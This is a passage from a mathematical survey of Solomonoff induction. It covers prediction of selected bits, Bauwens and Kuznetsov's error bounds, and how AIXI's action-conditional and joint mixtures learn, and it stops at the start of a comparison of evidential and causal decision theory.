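The proof fails if f can decline to predict by running forever. For example, in the *halting sequence*, the i-th bit is 1 if the i-th program stops and 0 otherwise. A rule can run the i-th program and predict 1 if it stops. Every prediction this rule makes is correct, but it runs forever at the zeros. It can't be changed to output "no prediction" at the zeros, because it would then decide which programs stop, which no program can do.

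With such a rule, a computer may find that the tenth bit of an output is wrong before it has an answer about the seventh. If it cuts the output at the tenth bit and the seventh later turns out to be wrong too, the same program has produced two cut strings, and one is the beginning of the other. The weights may then sum to more than one. If the computer waits for an answer about the seventh bit, it may wait forever. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that the theorem is false for rules of this kind but left the question open.

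### How the unnormalised predictor fails

On a sequence from a computable source, the probability M assigns to the output stopping tends to zero. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence in which each even bit repeats the bit before it, but this probability does not tend to zero. As a result, M's probability for the correct even bit fails to converge to one.

They began by constructing a string z after which M gives nearly all of its probability to stopping. For a chosen number n, the construction starts with the empty string and approximates M from below. Whenever the approximation of M(z0) or M(z1) exceeds $2^{-n}$, the construction adds the opposite bit to z. Each addition avoids a branch with probability above $2^{-n}$. These branches don't overlap, so there are fewer than $2^n$ additions. Once z stops growing, M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most $2^{-n}$.

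M(z) itself is much larger than this. A short program can carry out the same construction for a given n and print z bit by bit as it grows. This program never finds out that z is complete and simply prints nothing more. M(z) is therefore at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$, which shrinks far more slowly than $2^{-n}$ because n can be described in about 2 log n bits. Dividing gives

$$M(0\mid z)+M(1\mid z)\;\le\;\text{constant}\times 2^{\,1-n+K(n)} .$$

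With n = 30 and K(n) taken as 2 log n, this is about two in a million, times the constant.

The next step is to join such strings into one infinite sequence ω. Placing a string x in front of z can raise M's probabilities for the next bit by at most a factor of $2^{K(x)+K(\ell(x))}$, up to a constant, where ℓ(x) is the length of x. For each new z, n can therefore be chosen large enough to outweigh the effect of everything before it. At the end of each z, M gives almost no probability to the sequence continuing, although it does continue.

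The last step is to write every bit of ω twice, which gives a sequence that obeys the copying rule. Any program that prints the first n bits of ω and then stops can be turned into a slightly longer one that prints each bit twice except the last, which it prints once, and then stops. Similarly, ignoring every second bit turns a program for the doubled string into a program for the original. So after the odd bits at these places, programs that stop still have at least a fixed share of M's weight. If this share were 0.05, M's probability for the correct even bit would be at most 0.95 infinitely often.

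The failure is limited, because M's probability for the right bit also stays above some positive constant, as Lattimore and colleagues note. Any program that prints the history up to an odd bit can be filtered so that every odd bit appears twice and the program's own even bits are discarded. The filtered program prints the right even bit, and the filter adds only a fixed number of bits to its length. M's probability for the wrong bit is never higher than M_norm's, so it tends to zero. Someone who always bets on M's more probable bit would therefore bet correctly at every even position from some point on. For example, at a bad step M might give 0.3 to the right bit, 0.00001 to the wrong one, and the rest to stopping. The corresponding M_norm probabilities for the two bits would be 0.99997 and 0.00003.

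How bad the failure is depends on how we interpret the missing probability. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a mainstream view in work on agents, which equates the end of the sequence with the agent's death. On this view, M repeatedly has the false belief that the sequence is about to end. The paper instead proposes treating a semimeasure as a set of probability distributions, so that the missing probability represents ignorance. A value of 0.3 for the right bit would then mean a probability of at least 0.3, which is vague but not false.

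The result also depends on how M is defined. Lattimore and colleagues define it using a universal machine fed with coin flips. Bauwens and Kuznetsov allow M to be any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others, and they think the failure occurs for some of these but not all.

For repeated bits, it is easy to build a semimeasure that avoids the failure. Let N be the semimeasure obtained by passing the output of M's programs through a filter that supplies the copy of each odd bit, as long as the output has obeyed the rule so far. N gives no weight to strings that break the rule, so let V be the semimeasure obtained from only those programs whose output breaks it at some point. The average of N and V is at least half of M on every string, and it loses no probability at the even positions. Its probability for the right even bit tends to one without normalisation. No universal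 machine fed with coin flips produces this semimeasure, because for any string, such a machine has some programs that output the string and then stop.

A program can approximate M from below. It can also approximate M_norm, but without knowing whether its current estimate is too high or too low. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts this would not simply average over all measures that a program can approximate in the same way. Normalisation loses nothing for prediction, though, because predicting with M already requires dividing M(xb) by M(x), and the result has no guaranteed approximation from below either.

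### Other mixtures and random patterns

In the discussion of cousin_it's post, Scott Garrabrant argued that if Solomonoff induction learns such patterns, it does so because of which hypotheses it contains, not how it combines them. cousin_it restated the point using an arbitrary predictor P and a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are always the ones to which P assigns the lower probability. The construction gives equal weight to P and a hypothesis H that predicts every odd bit correctly with certainty but assigns probability 1/2 to each even bit being 1.

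In each pair of bits, H's weight halves at the even bit, and P's weight falls by at least half at the odd one. Just before an even bit, H therefore has at least twice P's weight. Even if P gives the correct even bit probability 1, the mixture gives it at most 2/3, and this bound never improves. M_norm avoids this problem because, whenever H is computable, a program can combine H's odd bits with the correct even bits. Adding a single incomputable H to the mixture could remove the guarantee.

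Other methods can credit a hypothesis for its predictions on the selected bits alone. Garrabrant pointed to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which still behaves well on predictable parts of a sequence after one adds incomputable hypotheses. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents a partial theory by the set of all probability measures consistent with it. Each partial theory has gamblers whose bets are sure to be profitable if the theory is true, and the forecaster learns from these bets. Kusum considers a simpler form of partial theory, which gives a computable interval for the probability of a 1 at each step. The copying rule has this form, with an interval from 0 to 1 at the odd positions and a single point, 0 or 1, at the even ones.

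Intervals can also describe random patterns, such as "every even bit is a fair coin flip". The theorem on M_norm covers only rules that determine a bit completely. Lattimore and colleagues left the random case open and expected it to need a different approach. *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* gives a simple version of the problem, in which a fair coin decides the odd bits and an adversary who sees all earlier bits chooses the even ones incomputably. The question is whether M's probability for a 1 at the odd positions converges to one half.

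Kosoy described another gap in the same discussion. Suppose a computable rule makes one future bit equal to a later one. The theorem guarantees a good prediction of the later bit once the sequence reaches it, but it does not show that M gives the two bits the same probability beforehand.

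## How many errors the predictor makes on selected bits

On any sequence that obeys a computable rule, M_norm's probability for the wrong bit tends to zero at the positions the rule fixes. The proof gives no rate, so it doesn't show that the total error is finite. For example, errors of 1/n at the n-th such position tend to zero, but their sum exceeds 14 after a million positions and grows without bound. For a sequence that a k-bit program prints from start to finish, the total error is at most about k ln 2. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the complexity of the rule, K(f), similarly limits the total when the other bits are arbitrary.

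In November 2026 Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the predictor's total error on selected bits can be infinite, even for repeated bits. But if one raises each error to any power γ above 1 before adding, the sum is always finite. For example, errors of 1/n have an infinite sum, but their squares add up to about 1.64.

### The bounds

Let $e_i$ be M_norm's probability for the wrong bit at the i-th selected position. Suppose a k-bit program can determine, for any string, whether the string obeys the pattern. Then for every γ above 1,

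$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} e_i^{\,\gamma}\;\le\;\text{constant}\times k^{2\gamma}\,2^{\gamma k}.$$

The constant depends on γ but not on the sequence, so the same bound holds for every sequence that obeys the pattern. With γ = 2, each error above 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the number of such errors is at most 100 times the bound. Convergence alone would not give a limit that holds for all these sequences. The limit is enormous, though, since for a 20-bit program the factor $2^{2k}$ alone is about a trillion.

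For γ = 1, Bauwens and Kuznetsov bound the total error over the first N bits by a constant times $k^2 2^k(\log N)^2(\log\log N)^2$. Some sequence of repeated bits has total error exceeding a constant times log N / log log N for infinitely many N. These bounds are far apart. If N is $2^{64}$, log N / log log N is about 11, while $(\log N)^2(\log\log N)^2$ is about 147,000. The lower bound also holds for other patterns in which free and fixed bits keep alternating, if N is replaced by the number of alternations.

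An older theorem gives a short proof that the total error can be infinite. Let x be the first n odd bits of a sequence with repeated bits. Any program that prints x and stops can be changed, by adding a fixed amount of code, to print every bit twice but get the last copy wrong. M therefore gives the resulting string a probability of at least a constant times m(x), where m is the universal distribution on finite strings. Dropping every second bit of the history just before the last copy leaves x, so M gives that history a probability of at most a constant times M(x). Dividing the first bound by the second shows that the error at the n-th copy is at least a constant times m(x)/M(x). Andreev and Kumok proved in 2014 that the sum of m(x)/M(x) over the prefixes x of some infinite sequence is infinite. Using that sequence for the odd bits makes the total error infinite.

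Bauwens and Kuznetsov adapted Andreev and Kumok's proof to find how fast the total grows.

### A game of weights and flow

The upper and lower bounds both come from a game that Alice and Bob play on the tree of binary strings. Alice places weights w(x) on strings, with a total of at most one. Bob sends at most one unit of flow into the tree and directs it along the branches, and B(x) is the amount that has reached x. Both players may add more at each turn, but neither can take anything back. Alice wins if the sum of $(w(x)/B(x))^\gamma$ along some branch exceeds a fixed limit s.

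Here w(x) is the probability of breaking the pattern just after x, and B(x) is the probability of reaching x. The error at x is the ratio w(x)/B(x).

If Bob has a computable winning strategy, the errors of M_norm are bounded above. The proof uses better and better approximations of M's probabilities for breaking the pattern as Alice's weights. Bob's replies then define a semimeasure B that a program can approximate from below, so M dominates B. M's probability of reaching each point x is therefore at least a fixed positive fraction of B(x), and each error is at most a fixed multiple of w(x)/B(x).

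If Alice has a computable winning strategy, she can play it against M by taking M as Bob's flow. A program can approximate her weights from below, so M must assign at least a constant times those weights to breaking the pattern. M_norm then makes large errors on the sequence given by her winning branch.

### Why Bob cannot hold the total at one

When γ = 1 and the limit is 1, Bob could stay within the limit if he knew Alice's final weights, but he must answer each move before he sees the next.

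Suppose Alice first places 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on the string 00, and keeps 1/2 in reserve. If she later places the reserve on the string 1, Bob should have sent half of the flow to 1 and the other half through 0 to 00, which gives a sum of 1 on each branch. If she places it on 01 instead, Bob should have sent all of the flow to 0, and from there one third to 00 and two thirds to 01. The sum is then 1/4 + 3/4 = 1 on both the branch through 00 and the branch through 01.

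Bob can't prepare for both. To survive the opening he needs

$$\frac{1/4}{B(0)}+\frac{1/4}{B(00)}\le 1 .$$

B(00) cannot exceed B(0), so B(0) must be at least 1/2. If Bob sends more than 1/2 to 0, less than 1/2 can ever reach 1, so Alice places her reserve there and gets a ratio above 1. If he sends exactly 1/2 to 0, all of it must go on to 00, and at most 1/2 can ever reach 01. Alice then places her reserve on 01, where the ratio is at least 1. The weight on 0 adds at least another 1/4, because B(0) cannot exceed 1, so her sum is at least 5/4.

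Alice can push the sum as high as she likes by repeating this idea. Suppose she has a strategy that reaches a sum of s. She places a small weight ε on 0 and plays scaled-down copies of the strategy in one branch after another below 0. If Bob sends too much flow to 0, she switches to the other side of the tree and plays the same strategy there with everything she has left. The possibility of this switch, which Andreev and Kumok call a threat, forces Bob to keep the flow to 0 low, which makes the ratio at 0 large enough to raise Alice's sum to s + ε.

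In Bauwens and Kuznetsov's version, ε is about $2^{-4s}$, and each gain makes the strings about 5s bits longer. The length needed to reach a sum of s therefore grows exponentially with s, so the sum after N bits grows only like log N. To obtain one infinite sequence, Alice starts a new game from the end of each winning string. Sharing her weight among all these games reduces the sum by the further factor of log log N.

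### How Bob wins when γ is above one

Bob uses the construction from the proof that m(x)/M(x) tends to zero, with Alice's weights in place of m. On any branch, fewer than $i(i+1)2^i$ strings have a ratio between $2^{-i}$ and $2^{1-i}$. With γ = 2, each of them contributes at most $4/4^i$, so together they contribute less than $4i(i+1)/2^i$. Summed over all i, this bound is 32. A few strings may have a ratio above 1, and correcting for them gives the published limit of 268 for γ = 2. For γ = 1.1, the limit is about 57,000. With γ = 1, the bound for each i is 2i(i+1), which grows with i, so the argument does not give a finite limit.

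None of these limits depends on k. The exponential factor comes only from translating the result back to M. Bob's semimeasure depends on the pattern, so M may give it a weight of only about $2^{-k}$, and each error may be up to about $2^k$ times the ratio in the game. It is unknown whether M_norm's actual errors can be close to that large.

### Learning to classify

The bound is much better for classification. Here the sequence consists of inputs, each followed by its label, and a k-bit program computes the label from the input within some fixed computable time limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the sum of the label errors, each raised to a power γ above 1, is at most a constant times $k^{1+\gamma}(\log k)^{2\gamma}$. With γ = 2 and k = 20, this expression is about 2.8 million. The corresponding expression for general patterns is about $1.8\times10^{17}$.

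The proof follows the *halving algorithm*, which Nick Littlestone described in 1988. Suppose there are $2^{20}-1$ candidate classifiers and one of them is always right. The algorithm predicts the label that most remaining candidates give, then discards the candidates that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov use this idea to divide all the sequences that the candidates allow. The first part of the tree follows the majority label after every input. When the true label goes against the majority, the sequence moves to a second part, which follows the majority among the remaining candidates, and so on. Each move at least halves the number of candidates, so k parts are enough. Bob then plays one game for each of the k parts instead of one for each of the million candidates. His strategy also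 depends only on k, not on which classifier is right, so the factor of $2^k$ disappears.

The time limit makes it possible to list the candidates. If a program has not answered in time, an arbitrary label counts as its answer. Any computable limit works, however long, but the choice affects the constant. The argument also needs all the candidates to make predictions at the same places. Classifiers do, because a label follows every input, but two general patterns may fix bits at different places.

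In the black-and-white film example, this bound does not depend on the complexity of the films, and the inputs can come from an adversary. But the plain total, with γ = 1, can be infinite even for a classifier that labels everything 0. A predictor that takes the inputs as given, without predicting them, avoids this problem.

### The sunrise with a black box

An infinite total has a strange consequence for beliefs about the whole future. After a long run of zeros, M is almost certain that the zeros will continue forever. Bauwens and Kuznetsov ask what happens when other information arrives between the zeros. In their example, each even bit is 0 if the sun rises that day, and the odd bits can be anything.

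M_norm's probability that tomorrow's even bit is 0 tends to one, as the theorem on selected bits requires. To find the probability that the sun rises every day, given the odd bits as they arrive, one multiplies the daily probabilities:

$$\prod_{i}(1-e_i)\;\le\;\exp\Big(-\sum_i e_i\Big).$$

If the errors have an infinite sum, the product of one minus each error is zero, no matter how late the product starts. For example, with errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the product over N days is 1/(N+1). With errors of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it never falls below one half. Laplace's rule gives zero probability to endless sunrises for this reason, and extra information can make M_norm do the same.

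Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine two people who predict with M. One sees the sunrises and some random bits, and becomes nearly certain that the sun will always rise. The other also reads the daily output of a black box that has no known connection with the sun. This person may come to expect that the sun will fail to rise some day, while becoming more and more certain that it will rise tomorrow. Only the belief about all future days goes wrong, because the probability that the sun rises on all of the next thousand days is a product of a thousand factors that each tend to one, so it also tends to one.

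Bauwens and Kuznetsov themselves give reasons for caution. The product is not an ordinary conditional probability, because it follows one stream of outputs from the black box and uses each output only once it has arrived, whereas an ordinary forecast would average over the outputs still to come. Also, a person who knows in advance which bits matter can use a predictor that takes the other bits as given. This doesn't help someone who fears several catastrophes involving overlapping bits and wants one consistent set of probabilities for all of them.

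A more serious limitation is that every such stream is incomputable, and the set of bad sequences has probability zero under every computable measure. If a computable source supplied the odd bits, Solomonoff's theorem would apply to the whole sequence, and the total error on the even bits would be finite with probability one.

But a stream can be bad even if no adversary who knows M chose it. Andreev and Kumok showed that their sequence can be the membership list of a set that a program can enumerate, with a 1 for each number in the set and a 0 for each number outside it. The halting sequence is one example of such a list. By the argument with m(x)/M(x), the black box's output can also be a list of this kind. Switching to another universal predictor changes m(x)/M(x) by at most a constant factor, so the same list is bad for all universal predictors.

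### Letting programs abstain

Predictors with a time limit can fail on selected bits in a cruder way. Garrabrant's *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015) describes an algorithm that imitates Solomonoff induction when time is short. To predict a distant output of a slow program E, the algorithm computes as many early outputs of E as it can, draws random programs until one quickly reproduces all of them, and uses that program's prediction. Ideally, if some of E's outputs look like flips of a biased coin, the algorithm would learn the bias.

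A month later Garrabrant (2015) gave an example in which it doesn't. Let f be a function for which computing f(n) takes $2^n$ steps, and suppose no method that is much faster can predict f(n) better than by treating it as a coin flip that gives 1 with probability 1/3. At each even position n, E outputs f(n). At position 2k+1, it outputs 1 if f(2k+1) and f($10^k$) differ, and 0 if they are equal.

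If the predictor has about n² steps at position n, it has 49 steps at position 7 and cannot compute f(7), which takes 128. The output there depends on two apparently random bits, so the right probability for a 1 is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. At position 1,000, the output is f(1,000), which takes far more steps than the predictor has, so the right probability for a 1 is 1/3. But the million steps it has by then are plenty to compute f(7). If f(7) is 0, the outputs at positions 7 and 1,000 must be equal.

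The algorithm keeps only programs that get every known output right. If both outputs are 1, a program that guesses each independently gets both right with probability 4/9 × 1/3 = 4/27, while a program that repeats its earlier guess does so with probability 4/9 = 12/27. If both outputs are 0, the probabilities are 10/27 and 15/27. Repeating the earlier guess is more likely to get both right in either case, so the remaining programs give a 1 at position 1,000 with probability 4/9. If f(7) is 1, they reverse the earlier guess and give a 1 with probability 5/9. The algorithm's predictions at powers of ten therefore switch between 4/9 and 5/9 and never settle at 1/3.

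This argument is not a full proof, as Garrabrant acknowledged in the discussion of the earlier post. M would not have this problem, because it has unlimited time and contains E. Like the failing mixtures in the previous section, the algorithm evaluates each hypothesis on all the bits together.

In *Subsequence Induction (draft)*, Garrabrant proposes to remedy this by letting programs abstain. When a program makes no prediction for a bit, the algorithm treats it as if it had given the algorithm's own probability, so the program's weight doesn't change. Researchers in online learning call such programs "sleeping experts".

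For example, half of the starting weight could go to the rule "every even bit is 0", which abstains on odd bits, and half to a fair coin. If the even bits are all 0, the combined probabilities of those 0s are 3/4, 5/6, 9/10, 17/18 and so on, regardless of the odd bits. The total error stays below ln 2, or about 0.69. More generally, on the bits that a program predicts, the product of the algorithm's probabilities for the correct bits is at least a fixed constant times the same product for the program. If the program is always right, its product is 1, so the algorithm's total error is finite even with γ = 1.

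*Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction (draft)* tried to stop programs from having to "double down on past mistakes" by testing them on only a sparse set of outputs, but a note in the draft reports an error. The method works only under a very restrictive condition on running times, and attempts to extend it had failed when the draft appeared. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) later showed that a computable algorithm can carry out logical induction.

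The same remedy does not work for M. The hypothesis "copy the odd bits, and otherwise agree with M_norm" depends on M_norm's own predictions, and no program can approximate the resulting probabilities from below. If a program could, M would dominate this hypothesis and the total error on repeated bits would be finite, which contradicts the lower bound.

Kusum avoids this problem with a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle may answer at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. A universal predictor with such an oracle has the copying hypothesis in its mixture. Kusum's inequality for logarithmic loss then implies that the total error on the selected bits is at most (K(f) + constant) × ln 2. Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for this kind of bound, but Kusum's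 applies to a different predictor from theirs.

### Cases that remain open

Kusum's theorem also covers random patterns with arbitrary bits in between. The expected total squared difference between the predictor's probability and the rule's is at most half of (K + constant) × ln 2, where K is the complexity of the rule. For M_norm, even convergence is unproved in this case. *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* raises the seemingly simpler question of whether M's predictions converge to a coin's bias when every bit is an independent flip of that coin and the bias is incomputable.

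Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the bound can be polynomial in k for general deterministic patterns. Their classification result extends to labels of any fixed length, but they could not prove it for labels of arbitrary length.

The case of rules that decline to predict by running forever is also unsettled. If a rule always halts along the actual sequence but may run forever on other strings, M_norm does converge, but the new error bounds do not apply. Those bounds require a program that can check every string against the pattern.

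When a predictor has limited time, the right prediction can be hard to define. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) considers a sequence that mixes facts about which programs halt with the digits of π at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A good predictor should be nearly certain of a digit if it has time to compute it, and otherwise give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. The difficulty is defining what it means for a predictor to have no relevant information about a digit it knows how to compute.

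## Treating actions as inputs or as data

AIXI takes the agent's actions as given and predicts only the percepts. Another option is to apply Solomonoff's M to the whole history, so that it predicts the actions too. Actions then count as evidence about the world. This changes what the agent provably learns about the actions it takes and what it believes about the actions it doesn't take.

### Programs that read actions

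In AIXI's model of the world, a program reads an action, prints a percept, reads the next action, and so on. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, describe such an environment as a machine that finds the actions on its input tape. The *action-conditional mixture* ξ weighs all these programs by their length:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

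Here $a_{1:t}$ stands for the first t actions and $e_{1:t}$ for the first t percepts. The sum runs over the programs q that print exactly these percepts when they read these actions. A program must print each percept before it reads the next action, so an action cannot affect earlier percepts.

*On-line probability, complexity and randomness* (Chernov, Shen and colleagues, 2008) developed a general theory of such probabilities. Its example is a tournament in which a referee tosses a coin before each game to decide who starts. The theory gives probabilities for the tosses but does not require them for the results of the games. A fair toss must not be predictable from earlier games, though later games may well depend on it. For an agent, percepts correspond to the tosses and actions to the games.

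The value of ξ for a history is the probability that the percepts in it would occur if the agent took the actions in it. ξ assigns no probabilities to the actions themselves, so adding an action to a history leaves the value unchanged. With two levers, the values after adding "left" and after adding "right" therefore sum to twice the value of the history so far. This means ξ is not a semimeasure as a function of the whole history.

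However, it has its own form of dominance. Chernov and colleagues proved that there is a largest function, up to a constant factor, among the functions of this kind that a program can approximate from below, and ξ is such a function. If a k-bit program computes an environment, ξ assigns every series of percepts at least about $2^{-k}$ times the probability that the environment assigns it, whatever the actions are.

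Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes AIXI's choice at step t in one line:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The agent's life ends at step m, and $r_i$ is the reward in percept $e_i$. The formula is easiest to read from the right. For each possible complete history, it multiplies the total future reward by ξ. It then sums over the last percept, picks the best last action, sums over the percept before that, and so on back to the current step.

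### A bound that holds for any actions

Suppose that the environment is deterministic and that a k-bit program computes each percept from the history. Let $p_t$ be the probability that ξ gives to the actual percept at step t. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p_t)\;\le\;k\ln 2+\text{constant},$$

whatever actions the agent takes. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove this for a classifier, with inputs in place of actions and labels in place of percepts. The same proof works for an environment whose percepts depend on the entire history.

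The proof multiplies the probabilities $p_t$ together. Each one is a fraction, with the value of ξ after the percept on top and its value before the percept below. The action between two percepts leaves ξ unchanged, so the top of each fraction equals the bottom of the next, and nearly everything cancels:

$$p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n=\xi(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n}).$$

The k-bit program prints the actual percepts when it reads the actual actions, so this product never falls below a constant times $2^{-k}$. Since 1 − p is at most −ln p, the sum of the errors is at most −ln of the product, which gives the bound.

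For a 20-bit environment, the total error is at most about 13.9, apart from the constant. This limit holds even if an adversary who knows ξ chooses the actions. By contrast, M_norm's total error on labels can be infinite even when every label is 0.

The cancellation also works for stochastic environments. The policy that picks the actions contributes the same factors to the true and predicted probabilities of a history, so these factors drop out of the comparison. The expected total squared error is then at most about K(μ) ln 2 for an environment μ, as in Solomonoff's theorem, even if the policy is uncomputable.

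None of this applies to actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose a 12-bit program gives a reward of 1 for either lever, and a 14-bit program gives 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right. Both programs match the rewards from any number of left pulls, so if the agent only pulls left, the shorter program always keeps four times the weight of the longer one. If no other programs mattered, ξ would assign an 80% probability to a reward of 1 from the right lever, however many times the agent had pulled the left one.

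If the 14-bit program is the true environment, this belief is badly wrong. It is still consistent with the bound, because the bound applies separately to each sequence of actions, just as M's bound applies separately to each run of zeros followed by a 1.

### Actions as evidence

Hutter's survey also suggested building an agent another way, by treating its actions as random variables distributed according to M and then conditioning on them. Wyeth and Hutter later analysed this proposal. The *joint mixture* is M applied to the whole history, and *joint AIXI* is the agent that plans with the joint mixture's percept predictions.

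The motivation for treating actions as data is that real agents are part of the world, so the laws that produce their percepts also produce their actions. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. A hypothesis in M can represent a hidden fact that makes both a certain action and a certain percept likely, but a program in ξ cannot, because it assigns no probability to actions.

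To predict a percept e after a history h and an action a, the joint mixture divides M(hae) by M(ha). Written as an average over M's hypotheses ν, with starting weights $w_\nu$, this is

$$M(e\mid ha)=\sum_\nu w_\nu(ha)\,\nu(e\mid ha),\qquad w_\nu(ha)=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(ha)}{M(ha)}.$$

The weight $w_\nu(ha)$ depends on the probability that $\nu$ assigned to the action $a$. Merely considering an action therefore shifts weight towards the hypotheses that assigned it higher probability.

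For example, suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about an agent with two levers. Under one, the agent pulls the right lever with probability 0.9, and this never brings a reward. Under the other, the agent pulls the right lever with probability 0.1, and this always brings a reward. If the right pull counts as data, the weights become

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9\quad\text{and}\quad 0.1,$$

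so the probability of a reward is 10%. If the right pull counts as an input, the weights stay equal and the probability is 50%.

The difference grows when the agent pulls the left lever instead. Suppose both hypotheses predict the same percept after a left pull, and each keeps its own action probabilities fixed across steps. Each left pull then multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by nine. The probability of a reward for pulling right rises from 10% to 50% after one left pull, 90% after two, and nearly 99% after three. The agent becomes confident about an action it has never tried, without seeing any percept that bears on it. With actions as inputs, the probability stays at 50%.

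This inference would be reasonable for someone watching a stranger whose habits follow one of the two hypotheses. It is less reasonable if the agent pulled left because it had calculated that left was better, since neither hypothesis then describes the pulls correctly.

### What the joint mixture learns

Joint AIXI chooses its actions by planning, and these choices may be harder to compute than anything in its mixture. M may therefore not dominate the source of the complete history, even if the environment is computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* identifies this as a basic defect of joint AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

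The test environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and the only percept is a reward equal to the action. A history is therefore a sequence in which each bit appears twice in a row, with the actions at the odd positions. M's failure on selected bits therefore carries over to the joint mixture. For some sequence of actions, the joint mixture infinitely often assigns the correct reward a probability below some fixed number less than one. If that number were 0.95, a hundred such steps would reduce the probability of the whole series of rewards to less than 0.6%, and in the limit it would be zero.

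A short program copies actions to rewards, so the action-conditional mixture always gives these rewards a probability of at least some positive constant. This gives Wyeth and Hutter's second result, that the joint mixture does not dominate AIXI's mixture.

M can predict percepts badly even though it dominates every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. One of these semimeasures is a mixture that pairs every policy π with every environment ν, giving each pair weight $2^{-K(\pi)}\times2^{-K(\nu)}$. In this mixture an action carries no information about the environment, and the percept predictions are those of ξ, up to a constant factor. But dominance concerns the probability of whole histories, which is a product of factors for actions and factors for percepts, so good predictions of actions can make up for bad predictions of percepts.

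The joint mixture does learn if it is normalised. Wyeth and Hutter show that in any computable deterministic environment, its probability for the actual percept tends to one along every infinite sequence of actions. Here the percepts are the selected bits, and the environment is the rule that determines them. If there are more than two possible percepts, they are first encoded in binary. Whether the result extends to environments with randomness depends on the unsolved case of random patterns.

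The negative results may not matter to joint AIXI in practice. They use action sequences chosen by an adversary, but joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that it may never produce such a sequence. In their test environment, an agent should always choose 1 to get rewards. If it did so from some point on, the history would be computable, and even the unnormalised M would learn to predict it. But nobody has proved that joint AIXI eventually does this, or that it behaves well in reasonable environments generally.

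Another response is to enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does this with an oracle, related to the reflective oracle, that answers questions about the mixture's own probabilities, and proves that such an oracle exists. When an agent plans with this mixture in a computable environment, one of its hypotheses describes the resulting history, and its predictions converge along that history. However, the agent can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which rules out optimal planning over an infinite future.

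### Planning many steps ahead

The theorem on the normalised joint mixture covers one percept at a time, but a planner multiplies probabilities over many steps, and the sunrise example suggests that this difference could cause problems. The following argument is an inference from Bauwens and Kuznetsov's result, which they do not apply to agents that plan with the joint mixture.

Suppose an environment copies each action to the reward, and M_norm's total error on the stream of actions is infinite. As with the sunrises, the agent becomes ever more certain that the next reward will match its action, but when the actions arrive one at a time, it gives zero probability to the claim that all later rewards will match their actions.

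Suppose, for example, that the error at step n is 1/n. After a million steps, the agent gives a probability of about 99.999% to a match at all of the next ten steps, but only 50% to a match at all of the next million. For a planner with a fixed horizon, the error within that horizon eventually becomes negligible. A planner whose horizon grows with its age could keep expecting a mismatch within its horizon, and so misjudge long plans. The action-conditional mixture doesn't have this problem. Its total error is finite, so the probability it gives to all later percepts matching the environment, along the actions taken, tends to one.

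Only incomputable streams of actions can have this effect. The plan "choose 1 from now on" continues any finite history in a computable way, so M_norm's total error along it is finite, although the bound depends on the history's complexity. A planner may therefore still find a simple plan that it evaluates correctly. It is unknown whether joint AIXI's own choices could form a stream that has this effect.

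### Where the joint mixture may predict better

Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate the joint mixture either. If they are right, the joint mixture would predict the percepts better by an unbounded factor on some histories, because it can use the actions as evidence.

A result by Andrej Muchnik, which Chernov and colleagues report, appears to confirm this for at least one choice of M, although neither paper makes the connection. Muchnik constructed a sequence that can be pictured as coin tosses by two referees on alternate days. Each referee's results are random, even for someone who knows all the earlier tosses of both, but the combined sequence is not.

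The joint mixture M assigns the first 2n tosses of the combined sequence a probability that exceeds $2^{-2n}$, their probability under fair coins, by an unbounded factor. This factor is the product of one factor for each referee's tosses, so at least one of the two is also unbounded. A predictor like ξ, which takes one referee's tosses as inputs and predicts the other's, can exceed the fair-coin probability by at most a constant factor for either referee. M therefore predicts at least one referee's tosses better than ξ does, by an unbounded factor.

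If this referee tosses second, treating the first referee's tosses as actions and the second's as percepts gives the history the conjecture requires. Otherwise, putting a dummy action in front of the sequence makes the first referee's tosses the percepts. Adding the dummy action may require a slightly different universal predictor, so the argument does not cover every choice of M.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

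Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent should treat its own action as evidence. *Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to choose the action that it would be best to learn one had taken. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action brings about. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, express the difference with a hidden state s, which may influence both the agent's action a and the percept e:

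$$\text{evidential: }\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,P(e\mid s,a)\qquad\qquad\text{causal: }\sum_s P(s)\,P(e\mid s,a)$$

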